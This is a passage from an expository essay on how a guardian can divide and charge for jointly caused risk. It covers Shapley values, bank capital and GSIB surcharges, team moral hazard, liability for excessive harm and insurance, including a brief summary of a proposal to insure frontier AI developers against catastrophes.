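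In the lethal waste example, charging each factory its marginal contribution gives a weaker incentive to clean up than charging its Shapley share. Suppose cleaning up costs each factory 30. Under marginal charges, neither factory pays anything while both pollute, so neither has a reason to stop. If both were clean, neither would start polluting, because a factory that pollutes alone pays 100. The factories could get stuck in the worse of these two equilibria, like the airlines that don't screen bags. Shapley charges remove the bad equilibrium, because a factory that cleans up while the other still pollutes saves 50, which is more than the 30 it spends.

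They can also lead to too much cleaning. If cleaning up costs one factory 20 and the other 90, saving the fish costs 110, which is more than the fish are worth. The factory with the lower cost cleans up to avoid its charge of 50. The other then faces a charge of 100 for polluting alone, so it spends 90 to clean up too.

Economists want the shares of a risk to add up to the total and to give each party the right incentives. Armenti, Crepey and colleagues list both aims among the properties that earlier researchers wanted. They call the first "full allocation" and the second "causal responsibility", which means that each party bears in full any risk it adds. With reacting waste, the two aims conflict if each factory can only choose whether to discharge.

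When parties can adjust their activity by small amounts, the gap between the total charges and the harm depends on how fast harm grows with activity. Suppose harm equals the parties' total activity raised to the power $s$, and each party pays for all its activity at the rate at which a small increase in total activity would raise harm. The charges then add up to $s$ times the harm. The guardian collects exactly the harm if harm is proportional to total activity ($s=1$), and twice the harm if $s=2$.

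### Harm that nobody makes worse

Philosophers call the harm from the lethal waste overdetermined, because either act alone would have caused it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed on its own. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so if we look only at the effects of each act separately, neither person seems to have harmed anybody.

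Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone changes nothing. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the lethal waste case, this group is the two factories.

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in *Group Morality* (1987) that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does. Suppose traffic is moving too fast, but any driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash. The drivers as a group should slow down, yet each is right to keep up with the rest. On this view, a factory may be doing nothing wrong by discharging waste into a lake that its neighbour has already ruined. The two are at fault as a group, and someone has to get them to stop together.

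Under both views, a guardian should look at the group, but neither gives a way to divide a charge. Parfit's test also doesn't always identify a single group. Suppose three factories are discharging, and the discharge from any two is enough to kill the fish. Two factories would have to stop to save the fish, and any two would do, so there are three smallest groups. The Shapley value is 33 for each factory, which divides the charge but doesn't determine who did wrong.

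### Dividing capital inside a bank

Banks have to divide risk among their own divisions. A bank holds capital to absorb losses, and because its divisions rarely all have their worst year at once, it needs less than they would need separately. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, asks how to share this saving fairly, and sets three conditions:

- **No undercut:** no division, or group of divisions, receives a larger share than the capital it would need alone.
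- **Symmetry:** divisions that add the same risk to every group receive the same share.
- **Riskless allocation:** a division that holds only cash receives credit for exactly that cash.

Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) explain the no-undercut condition in terms of stability, meaning that no division gains by withdrawing. Suppose two divisions would each need capital of 60 alone but together would need only 100. Any split of the 100 that assigns neither division more than 60 is stable, and if the two are interchangeable, symmetry requires 50 each.

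Denault recommends the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value. The divisions all grow in proportion from nothing to full size, rather than joining whole, and each one's share is the total risk it adds along the way. If doubling every division doubles the risk, each share equals the division's size times its marginal contribution per unit. This is the case where $s$ is 1, so the shares also add up to the total risk.

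No split of the 100 can meet the no-undercut condition when the wastes react. Each factory does no harm alone, so any split assigns at least one of them more than the zero it would bear by itself. Denault's approach suits a bank because its divisions never need more capital combined than they would separately. A guardian worried about joint failure often faces the opposite case, in which the parties together create a danger that none of them would create alone.

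### Causing a crisis and taking part in one

To apply the Shapley value to a banking system, Tarashev and colleagues calculate the risk of every possible group of banks and average the risk each bank adds. Their main measure of risk is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes. They compare the Shapley approach with a simpler one, which takes the system's crises as given and calculates each bank's expected loss in them.

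*Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017), by Viral Acharya and colleagues, is the best-known work on the simpler kind of measure. It uses systemic expected shortfall, which is how far a bank is expected to fall below its target capital when the banking system as a whole is short of capital. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, call this participation, as opposed to contribution. Participation is a fair basis for pricing insurance against crises, because it reflects what the insurer would expect to pay out for each bank. It is a weaker guide to how much a bank makes crises more likely or more severe.

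The two measures can rank the same banks in opposite order. Tarashev and colleagues give an example with five small banks, each making up 7% of the system, and five large ones, each making up 13%. All are equally likely to fail. Risk here is the loss that the system has a 0.1% chance of exceeding. The table shows the small banks' combined share of this risk.

| | Contribution | Participation |
|---|---|---|
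| Banks' fortunes less closely linked | 34% | 0% |
| Banks' fortunes more closely linked | 28% | 100% |

When the links are weaker, a loss of exactly that size means two large banks have failed, so participation attributes all the risk to the large banks. When the links are stronger, it means four small banks have failed, so participation attributes all the risk to the small banks. The example is extreme because every failed bank loses the same fraction of its debts, so losses come in fixed steps. Tarashev and colleagues acknowledge that variable losses would make the difference between the small and large banks less stark.

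The participation and contribution measures can disagree even when risk is measured by expected shortfall, which averages over many outcomes. In another example, with four banks of equal size, bank C is the most likely to fail but usually fails alone, whereas bank D is the least likely to fail but tends to fail with others. Participation assigns 26% of the risk to C and 25% to D, and contribution assigns 20% to C and 27% to D. Removing D from the system would reduce expected shortfall from 18.4 cents per dollar to 15.3, while removing C would reduce it only to 17.6. A guardian trying to prevent joint failure should therefore worry more about D.

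Loans between banks are another reason the two measures disagree. If one bank's failure brings down a bank that lent to it, participation attributes the risk to the lender, whose creditors bear the loss. Contribution splits it equally between lender and borrower. Drehmann and Tarashev also imagine a clearing bank that only passes loans between other banks and has no other customers. Its participation is zero, but it contributes about 4.5% of the system's risk because it links banks that would otherwise be unconnected.

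Drehmann and Tarashev then applied both measures to 20 large international banks, using accounts from the end of 2009. In one version of the lending network, the same bank ranked first on both measures, but another ranked joint eleventh on contribution and eighth on participation, where its share was about 60% larger. The network was partly guesswork, because the public accounts don't show which banks lend to which. For one bank, contribution was two thirds higher when the model concentrated loans among a few pairs of banks than when it spread them as evenly as possible.

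Garratt, Webber and Willison show in *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* that a bank's share also depends on what counts as a crisis. Suppose three banks make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a system. If a crisis occurs when banks making up more than 60% of the system fail, the failure of the largest bank and either of the others is enough to cause one. The Shapley values are then 67%, 17% and 17% of the harm. If the threshold is 75% and the banks are unchanged, both of the larger banks must fail to cause a crisis, and the values become 50%, 50% and zero.

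A bank's share of the risk also changes with the economy. The IMF's *Systemic Risk and the Redesign of Financial Regulation* (2010) describes a surcharge that depends on a bank's marginal contribution to systemic risk and its own chance of failing. In its simulation of six banks, when one particular bank failed, banks holding 28% of the system's capital fell into distress at the peak of the credit cycle, compared with 84% at the bottom. A surcharge based on these figures would rise in a recession, when banks can least afford it. The IMF therefore considers setting each bank's rating at its worst level over the cycle, or averaging over time.

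Tarashev and colleagues show that if two banks differ only in size, then under fairly weak conditions the larger bank's share of expected shortfall is greater at least in proportion to its size. In one of their examples, each large bank is five to six times the size of a small one but contributes about 18 times as much risk, because a large bank's failure is more often part of an extreme loss. A charge proportional to size would therefore be too low for the largest banks.

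### The surcharge on the largest banks

In practice, regulators use simpler methods than the Shapley value. They require global systemically important banks (GSIBs) to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) explains the American version. A large bank whose failure would do twice as much harm as a reference bank's should be half as likely to fail, so that the expected harm from each is the same.

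To convert this into capital, the Fed needed to know how much safer extra capital makes a bank. It used the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American banks from 1987 to 2014, and estimated that the probability of failure is proportional to $e^{-k/2.18}$, where $k$ is capital as a percentage of assets weighted by risk. If $H$ is the harm from the large bank's failure and $H_r$ the harm from the reference bank's, equal expected harm requires

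$$H e^{-k/2.18}=H_r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2.18\,\ln\frac{H}{H_r},$$

where $k$ is now the surcharge. Each doubling of harm adds about 1.5 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. The Fed measured harm by a score, and JPMorgan Chase scored 473. Its surcharge would be 2.8% if the reference were a bank on the borderline of being a GSIB, which scored 130. It would be 11% if the reference were a bank with $50 billion in assets, which scored 3, or as much as 12.4% after including statistical uncertainty. The Fed thought both reference banks were defensible and chose the borderline one for this score partly to match international standards.

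American banks receive two scores. Both cover size, complexity, links to other financial firms and business across borders. The international score also measures how hard the bank would be to replace, while the American one measures the bank's reliance on short-term funding that lenders can quickly withdraw. This difference can reverse the order in which two banks rank.

| | International score | American score |
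|---|---|---|
| **Bank of America** | 311 | 559 |
| **Goldman Sachs** | 248 | 585 |

Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under the international ones. Each bank has to hold whichever surcharge is higher.

The formula considers one failure at a time, and neither score measures how similar the banks' portfolios are. It would not reflect that the two diversified banks in the earlier example always fail together. The Fed also assumed that harm is proportional to the score, although it thought harm probably grows faster than the score, which would justify larger surcharges for the biggest banks. It considered setting each surcharge where the marginal cost to society equals the marginal benefit, but warned that every available method was highly sensitive to its assumptions.

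### Dividing a safety target among subsystems

Engineers often start with a limit for the whole system and divide it among the parts. The European guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, roughly a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's systems. This gives a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all the systems together. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, an admittedly arbitrary number. Each condition gets an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times the limit for all the systems together.

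Adding the probabilities works here because any one of these failures is enough to cause a catastrophe, and they are too rare to coincide often. If a catastrophe requires two failures at once, engineers multiply the probabilities instead. For a target of 1 in 10,000, each of two independent subsystems may fail with probability 1 in 100. But suppose 5% of each subsystem's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables both. The probability that both fail is then about 5.9 in 10,000, nearly six times the target, even though each subsystem's owner has met its own target. The owner of the whole therefore has to keep responsibility for shared causes.

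Splitting the risk equally is rarely the cheapest option. Suppose a system is allowed a 1% chance of failing each year, and either of two subsystems can bring it down. Limiting a subsystem's annual chance of failure to $p$ per cent costs $1/p$ for one and $4/p$ for the other. If each is allowed a 0.5% chance, the total cost is 10. Allowing the more expensive subsystem twice the risk of the cheaper one reduces the cost to 9, with the same risk to the whole system.

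Tarashev and colleagues find something similar for banks. In one example, large banks had little exposure to shocks that hit every bank, while small banks had a lot. Keeping system-wide risk at the same level required total capital of 4.6% of assets if each bank contributed equally to that risk for its size, and 4.4% if all banks held the same percentage of capital. The arrangement that needed the least capital required 4.3%. The Shapley value measures how much risk each party contributes, not how much it would cost that party to reduce it.

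### How parties can lower their measured share

To find the cheapest split, the guardian needs to know the parties' costs. If it asks, the supplier of an easy subsystem has a reason to call it difficult. Alpcan (2018), in *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management*, shows that divisions of a firm have the same incentive to misreport. When a risk manager asks how much they benefit from security spending, they can exaggerate or understate the benefit to receive more help. Alpcan proposes instead to adjust the incentives repeatedly in response to what the divisions do.

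Parties can also reduce their combined Shapley value by merging, without making anyone safer. Suppose the fish die only if all three factories release their waste, so each factory has a Shapley value of 33. If two of them merge and carry on as before, the guardian now counts two parties and charges each 50. The merged firm pays 50 instead of the 67 its two factories paid before, and the third factory pays 50 instead of 33.

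Banks can also reduce their surcharges by timing their activity. Under current American rules, surcharges rise in steps, so a bank that scores 230 must hold half a percentage point more capital than one that scores 229. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that is $5 billion. Some of the measurements are taken on a single date, so a bank near a boundary can lower its surcharge by cutting back at the end of December and expanding again in January. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, would average these measurements over the year. It would also shrink the steps from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

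The American score currently divides a bank's short-term borrowing by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. The Fed also proposes to replace this ratio with the amount of borrowing. Under the current formula, a bank with $100 billion of short-term borrowing and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 35 points. If it adds another $400 billion of risk-weighted assets without borrowing more short-term, it gets only 25, although other parts of its score may rise. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The split is unsurprising, since the current ratio favours banks with large risk-weighted assets. By 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise the new surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and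 GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Even accurate shares may not show that the total risk has risen. The international score divides each bank's figures by a worldwide total, so if every bank doubled its business, no bank's score would change. The American score would rise, because it mostly uses fixed multipliers. Under the proposal, the Fed would adjust those multipliers every year for inflation and economic growth, so a bank that grew only as fast as the economy would keep roughly the same score.

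## Making each party pay for the harm it does to the whole

If the parties could settle a shared risk among themselves, nobody would need to divide it for them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will reach the arrangement that is cheapest for the group as a whole, no matter whom the law holds responsible.

Suppose a factory's waste does harm of 100 to a fishery, and a filter costing 60 would prevent it. If the law makes the factory pay for the harm, it buys the filter and saves 40. If the law lets the factory pollute, the fishery can pay it 80 to install the filter, which leaves each of them 20 better off. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the law determines who pays for it.

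On this view, a guardian only has to make clear who has which rights and enforce the contracts the parties then make. That might be enough for the two railway companies in the first example, because each saves 1 if both promise thorough care, and each could inspect the other's work.

### Why bargaining often fails

Coase's conclusion holds only if everyone affected can take part in the bargain and knows what is at stake. They must also be able to reach a deal cheaply, enforce it and pay what they promise. Coase stressed that making and enforcing deals is often expensive.

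A deal gets harder to reach as the number of parties grows. Suppose ten factories each need a filter costing 6, and waste from any one of them would kill the fish. The fishery would pay up to 100 for all ten filters, which cost only 60. But each factory knows that its refusal would wreck the deal, so it can hold out for a large part of the 40 to be gained. If each demands more than 10, the fishery does better to let the fish die. When there are many victims, the difficulty is free riding, since a thousand anglers who each lose 0.1 would all prefer somebody else to pay for the filters.

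Some victims can't bargain. In the sander example, the track owner and the train operator would bargain over the £7 million of damage to their property, but not the £20 million of harm to passengers. The buyer of a heavy car can't negotiate with the person it will one day hit, and nobody can negotiate with people who aren't born yet. People who reach an agreement may even gain at the expense of those left out, as when two towns agree to send their floods to somebody else's farmland.

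A party that causes catastrophic harm may be unable to pay for it. If a company worth 2,000 promises compensation of 10,000, the promise isn't credible. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) study people who work on a project in sequence and can make deals with one another. Because each person can lose only a limited amount, Coase's conclusion doesn't apply, and the split of the gains affects how well the project goes as well as who gets richer.

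### Paying for one's own harm

Where bargaining fails, the law can make whoever causes a harm pay for it. *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2005) compares three ways of doing this, using the example of a factory whose smoke does harm of 150 to its neighbours. The factory can reduce the harm by 30 if it spends 15 on precautions, and by another 20 if it produces less, which costs it 10 in profit. Each measure prevents more harm than it costs, so the best level of harm is 100.

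| Rule | What the factory does | Harm | Factory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: pay for all harm | Takes precautions and produces less | 100 | 100 |
| Negligence: pay for harm that proper precautions would have prevented | Takes precautions only | 120 | 0 |
| Liability for excessive harm: pay for harm above 100 | Takes precautions and produces less | 100 | 0 |

Under negligence, a careful factory pays nothing however much it produces, so it produces too much. Under both of the other rules, the factory can spend 25 to reduce its payments by 50, so its incentive is the same. Those two rules differ only in whether the factory or its neighbours bear the remaining 100.

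All three rules require the guardian to know what each party did or how much harm it caused, but often the guardian can measure only the total. For example, rain washes fertiliser off many farms into one river, and a water sample doesn't show whose fertiliser it was.

### Dividing a joint harm

Suppose two companies pollute the same river, and the expected harm is 300 if neither acts. Each company can spend 60 to cut the harm by 100. Removing the last 100 would cost 150, which isn't worthwhile. It is therefore best for the whole if each company spends 60, which brings the total of harm and precautions to 220.

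If each company pays half of the harm, spending 60 saves it only 50, so neither acts. The same happens with the Shapley charges on the reacting waste. If each company pays for all of the harm, both act, but the guardian then collects 200 for the remaining 100 of harm.

Dividing the harm differently wouldn't help. Once both companies have acted, harm is 100, and if either stops, it rises to 200. The guardian sees only the total and can't tell which company stopped. To keep both companies from stopping, each one's payment must rise by at least 60 when harm goes from 100 to 200. Together the payments must then rise by at least 120, but they can rise by only 100 if they always have to add up to the harm.

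Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this difficulty is general. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the article, states the theorem as follows. There are $n>1$ members of a team, and member $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ that costs it $v_i(a_i)$. Together they produce $x(a)$, which rises with everybody's effort, though never at an increasing rate. Only $x$ is observable. Member $i$ receives a share $s_i(x)$, and the shares must add up:

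$$\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)=x\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Let $a^*$ be the efforts that maximise $x(a)-\sum_i v_i(a_i)$, and suppose every member's effort in $a^*$ is above zero. Then no sharing rule of this kind makes $a^*$ a Nash equilibrium. For a shared risk, $x$ is the harm the parties prevent.

To see why, suppose that one member slackens just enough to reduce output $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. At the best level of effort, the last bit of work costs about as much as it produces, so the slacker saves about $\varepsilon$. To deter this, the slacker's share has to fall by at least that much. But since nobody knows who slackened, every member's share has to fall by about $\varepsilon$ whenever output falls by $\varepsilon$. The $n$ shares must therefore fall by about $n\varepsilon$ in total, but they also have to add up to output, which has fallen by only $\varepsilon$.

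The problem is slightly less severe in the river example than in the theorem, because the companies can't adjust their effort gradually. If the precaution cost 40 instead of 60, paying half the harm would be enough to make both companies act. When parties can adjust gradually, there is always a last step that is worth taking for the whole but not for a party that receives only part of the benefit.

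### An outsider to absorb the difference

The theorem no longer applies if the payments don't have to add up to the team's output. Border describes a scheme in which every member receives a fixed reward if output reaches the best level, and nothing if it falls even slightly short. Each member's reward outweighs the effort, so nobody slackens as long as the others don't. Somebody outside the team has to keep the output that the members forfeit. Holmstrom saw this as a role for the owner of a firm, and suggested that it gives firms whose owners are outside the team an advantage over partnerships. For a shared risk, the outsider can be a guardian that collects payments totaling more than the harm.

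Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that such schemes are weak because, once output has fallen short, all the members would rather cancel the contract and share what they have produced. An outsider with a claim to the money will object, but that outsider also gains when the team fails. A guardian funded by its own fines would gain from failure too, so the money should go elsewhere. Cooter and Porat suggest that towns sharing a lake could agree by contract to pay for overfishing, with the money going to a charity. If the payments went to the victims instead, and rose with their losses, the victims might take less care.

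Rasmusen also shows that the theorem depends on the members' attitude to risk. If they dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, a contract whose shares add up can work. One such contract punishes a randomly chosen "scapegoat" when output is low and divides the proceeds among the rest. Another, the "massacre", punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who collects everything. The massacre works whenever any contract that adds up does, because it is the riskiest gamble for anyone considering slacking off. A regulator seems unlikely to adopt either contract, and large companies tend to mind such gambles less than individuals do.

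Better information is a more practical way around the theorem. Miller (1997) finds that the shares can add up to the total if one partner sees what at least one other partner does and reports on it. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, measuring several results instead of one can also be enough. With three parties that each make a single choice, two separate measurements are usually sufficient. A guardian that can test a river for two pollutants may therefore be able to divide the harm exactly, while one that measures only the total can't.

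### Charging everyone for the total

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, whose journal version appeared in 1988, applies the idea of an outsider to farms that drain into the same stream. If $x$ is the pollution in the stream and $\bar x$ is the target, farmer $i$ pays

$$T_i=\begin{cases}t_i(x-\bar x)+k_i & \text{if } x>\bar x,\\ t_i(x-\bar x) & \text{if } x\le\bar x.\end{cases}$$

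The first term is a tax on pollution above the target, which becomes a subsidy when the stream is cleaner than the target. The second, $k_i$, is a fixed penalty for missing the target. The guardian can use either or both. If it uses only the tax, and each unit of pollution does the same harm, every farmer's tax rate should equal the full harm per unit. Ten farmers together then pay ten times the excess harm in a bad year and receive ten times the benefit in a good one. Segerson acknowledges that the subsidies could far exceed the value of the cleaner water.

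A fixed penalty avoids this expense but may have to be large, because the weather also affects the stream. Suppose a strip of grass along the bank costs a farmer 10 a year and lowers the chance of missing the target from 30% to 25%. The penalty must be more than 200 to make the grass worthwhile, and a farmer who plants it still pays the penalty one year in four.

The guardian only has to test the water, and farmers can choose the cheapest methods for their own land. But to set the right rates, the guardian needs to know what those methods cost, how much harm the pollution does and how each farm affects the stream. Segerson also warns that charging farmers different rates might count as illegal taxation.

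Cooter and Porat keep the charge on everyone but drop the subsidy. Under their rule of total liability for excessive harm, each party pays for all the harm above the best level, whoever caused it. In the river example, the guardian sets the target at 100. Each company avoids a charge of 100 by spending 60, so both act and neither owes a charge.

The rule suits interface risks because nobody has to decide whose fault a failure was. Cooter and Porat imagine one hospital that diagnoses melanoma and another that treats it. Twenty percent of their patients die, compared with 15% under the best medical practice. The extra deaths could come from late diagnosis or poor treatment. If each hospital has to pay for all the extra deaths, each has a reason to improve its own work and help the other do the same. The hospitals could also lower their death rate by turning away patients with advanced cancer,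 so the guardian would have to prevent that.

Florida has used a milder version for phosphorus that runs off farms into the Everglades. As Cooter and Porat describe it, a tax on all farmers in the area started at $24.89 an acre in 1996 and was due to rise in steps to at most $35. Farmers could avoid the increases if phosphorus in the whole basin fell by more than 25% from its level in 1979–88. The increases resemble Segerson's fixed penalty because they depend on whether the group meets the target.

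Cooter and Porat recommend their rule only where the guardian can measure total harm and calculate its best level, and where there aren't too many parties. If the guardian doesn't know the best level, it can start with a lenient target and tighten it every year. When the parties would rather pay than cut any further, the target has become slightly too strict.

Charges on the total also affect how many parties take part in an activity. Suppose five factories each do harm of 100 even after taking every worthwhile precaution. If each pays for the total harm, it pays 500, so too few firms will want to open factories. Superfund, the American law on hazardous waste sites, sometimes works this way, because a site's owner can face an enormous clean-up bill for waste that others left there. If each factory pays only for excessive harm, it pays nothing for the 100 it causes, so slightly too many will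 open. Cooter and Porat would correct this with an entry tax of 100 per factory. If each factory paid for the total harm, the correction would instead be a subsidy of 400 each.

### When the parties make deals

Whether a rule works can depend on whether the parties can make a deal. The table returns to the two companies on the river.

| Each company pays for | Acting separately | Acting together |
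|---|---|---|
| Half the harm | Neither acts, harm is 300 | Both act, harm is 100 |
| All the harm | Both act, harm is 100 | They also remove the last 100, harm is 0 |
| All harm above 100 | Both act, harm is 100 | Both act, harm is 100 |

If each company pays half, Coase's argument applies to the two companies. Each precaution costs 60 and saves them a combined 100, so they agree to take both. If each pays for all the harm, removing the last 100 of harm saves them a combined 200, so they spend 150 on it, although it is worth only 100 to everybody else. Segerson's subsidy would have the same effect, since each company would receive 100 for the same reduction. Liability for excessive harm gives the right result in both columns.

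This requires an accurate target. In an example from Cooter and Porat, five polluters each do harm of 100, and the guardian mistakenly sets the target at 400 instead of 500. Each polluter then pays for the full excess of 100. A polluter acting alone won't cut any further, because it would spend more than it saved. But if the five cut the total harm to 400, together they save 500, so they may spend far more on the reduction than it is worth. If the target is too lenient, polluters stop cutting once they reach it.

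Deals can also make a rule work where it would otherwise fail. Cooter and Porat assume that harm doesn't level off as pollution increases, which excludes the example in the last section, where either factory's waste is enough to kill all the fish. If each factory in that example has to pay the full 100, neither saves anything by cleaning up alone. But if they can agree to clean up together, each will spend 30 to avoid paying 100.

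More worryingly, a company with plenty of cash could pollute above the target to drive a weaker competitor out of business, since both companies pay the same charge for every unit of excess harm. Cooter and Porat reply that firms that share a river often don't share a market, and that competition law already deals with such tactics. Both points are fair, but a guardian that can't tell who polluted will also struggle to prove who did so on purpose.

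### Charges on the total in the laboratory

Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four of these charges, some with a fixed penalty like Holmstrom's and others closer to Segerson's tax. He found that a well-designed charge could bring the group to the right total, even under uncertainty and with experienced players. An earlier experiment by Haig Nalbantian and Andrew Schotter had suggested that a group would reach its target only with costly monitoring or competition between teams. But no charge in Spraggon's experiment made every individual comply, so people who did the right thing could still face heavy fines.

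Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, gives figures for a tax and subsidy of Segerson's kind. Groups of six played 25 rounds. In each round, every player chose a number, which stood for pollution, and earned

$$25-0.002\,(x_{\max}-x)^2-0.3\,(X-150),$$

where $x$ is the player's number, $x_{\max}$ is the highest number open to that player, and $X$ is the group's total. Without the charge, everybody would choose their maximum and the total would be 600. With it, each player earns most by going 75 below the maximum, whatever the others do, and the total is then 150. In some groups, every player had a maximum of 100. In others, three "large" players had a maximum of 125 and three "small" ones had a maximum of 75.

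| Group | Average total (target 150) | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Identical players who know each other's payoffs | 158 | 96% |
| Identical players who know only their own | 151 | 89% |
| Mixed players who know each other's payoffs | 170 | 85% |
| Mixed players who know only their own | 197 | 80% |

There were only three groups of each type, so small differences in the table mean little. But even the worst average was far below 600.

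The gain was smaller when the wrong players made the cuts. If everybody in a mixed group chooses 25, the group hits the target exactly but achieves only 89% of the possible gain, because the large players cut too much and the small ones too little. Real groups also made this mistake. When players in mixed groups knew each other's payoffs, the large ones should have chosen 50 but averaged 35, and the small ones should have chosen 0 but averaged 22. The large players earned about $7 over the session and the small ones about $14. When players knew only their own payoffs, some large players went bankrupt.

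The formula also shows how much one player's faults can reduce the others' earnings. If all six identical players choose 25, each earns 13.75. If one of them chooses 100 instead, that player's earnings fall by 11.25 to 2.50, while the other five each end up with a loss of 8.75, a drop of 22.50.

Cooter and Porat answer the charge of collective punishment by pointing out that when everybody behaves rationally, the group meets its target and nobody pays. They add that the other members have a strong incentive to help anyone who makes mistakes. The first answer is weak if real parties behave like the players in these experiments, who often didn't choose the best number even when they knew everybody's payoffs. The second is more convincing for two hospitals than for several hundred farms, whose owners might not know who needs help.

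### Parties too poor to pay

The part of a charge that a party can't pay has no effect on its behavior. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of an accident that does harm of 10,000, and can halve that chance by spending 60. The precaution is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by 100. A firm with assets of 10,000 will take it if liable for the harm. But a firm with assets of 2,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 1% of 2,000, or 20, and it won't spend the 60. The precaution saves a firm money only if its assets exceed about 6,000. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the harm it does judgment-proof.

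When every party is liable for the whole of a joint harm, each needs enough money to cover all of it. A party that lacks the money can also hurt the rest. Suppose five factories have a joint target of 500, and a bankrupt one does harm of 150 instead of 100. The other four then owe 50 each, 200 in total, for harm that none of them caused. Cooter and Porat suggest that the guardian could raise the target to 550. That would be fairer to the four, but parties that expect such relief have less reason to help a struggling neighbour clean up.

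The guardian can instead charge for the risk in advance. The firm in the example would pay 200 a year without the precaution and 100 with it. Even a firm with assets of 2,000 can afford either charge, and it now has a good reason to spend 60 on the precaution, because doing so lowers its charge by 100. But the guardian has to estimate the chance of an accident and check the firm's precautions, whereas liability only requires it to measure the harm afterwards.

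### When insurance reduces risk

An insurer can take over that job. If the law requires the small firm to insure itself for the full 10,000, and the insurer can check its precautions, a fair premium is 200 without them and 100 with them. The firm then spends 60 on precautions to save 100 on its premium, and accidents become half as likely. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm loses even the small incentive it had when its own 2,000 was at stake. Victims still receive compensation, but the insurance spreads the risk without reducing it.

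The firm wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Without it, the firm expects to lose 2% of 2,000, or 40 a year, which is much less than the 160 it would spend on the premium and the precaution together.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard. Insurance creates moral hazard by weakening the policyholder's reason to take care. Insurers can counteract this by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, adjusting premiums to the risk or refusing to cover careless firms. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

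Trout thinks insurance can help most where something already distorts the parties' decisions. They may be too poor to pay for the harm they could do, expect the government to rescue them, or be overconfident. Insurance can help less with small risks and accidents caused by a firm's products, because market forces already give the firm a reason to take care. Whether insurers fulfill this potential depends on the kind of risk and policyholder, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Critics cite insurers that undercharged to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

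An insurer is also bound by the liability rule. In the river example, if each company is liable for half the harm and has its own insurer, a precaution that costs one company 60 saves its insurer only 50 in claims, which is too little to fund a discount that covers the cost. But if one insurer covers both companies, it saves 100 and can offer either company a discount of 70. Like the owner of both track and trains, it has a reason to reduce all the harm for which the two are liable. The same would be true of an insurer that covered both airlines in the baggage example.

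Trout recommends something similar for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable systems. Trout thinks these companies take too little care over catastrophic risks because they are racing for market share and their young industry is overconfident. They also spend too little on safety research, because it is expensive at the outset and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Trout therefore proposes that a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. This is unlikely to happen unless the law requires developers to insure. The requirement should focus on catastrophic risks and prevent a developer from setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

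An insurer can run out of money too. If it has capital of 50,000 and a catastrophe would do harm of a million, it can lose only 5% of that, so its premiums and inspections need not reflect the rest. To make the parties take the full loss into account, the guardian would have to charge them for the risk in advance or limit the activity directly.

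## Rules that forbid global risk to rise

A guardian that limits an activity directly doesn't need to calculate a charge for it. The simplest limit is a no-increase rule, which prohibits any rise in risk above a baseline. Before applying it, the guardian has to decide whose risk counts, over what area, what the baseline is, and whether to measure a rate or a total.

### Four choices

Suppose a railway company wants to run faster trains on its northern line. Journeys on that line would rise from 100 million to 200 million a decade, partly because passengers would switch from the southern line. The table shows expected deaths per decade.

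| | Today | With the new trains |
|---|---|---|
| Northern line, passengers | 4 | 5 |
| Northern line, people at level crossings | 2 | 4 |
| Southern line, passengers | 6 | 3 |
| Southern line, people at level crossings | 2 | 1 |
| **Whole network** | **14** | **13** |

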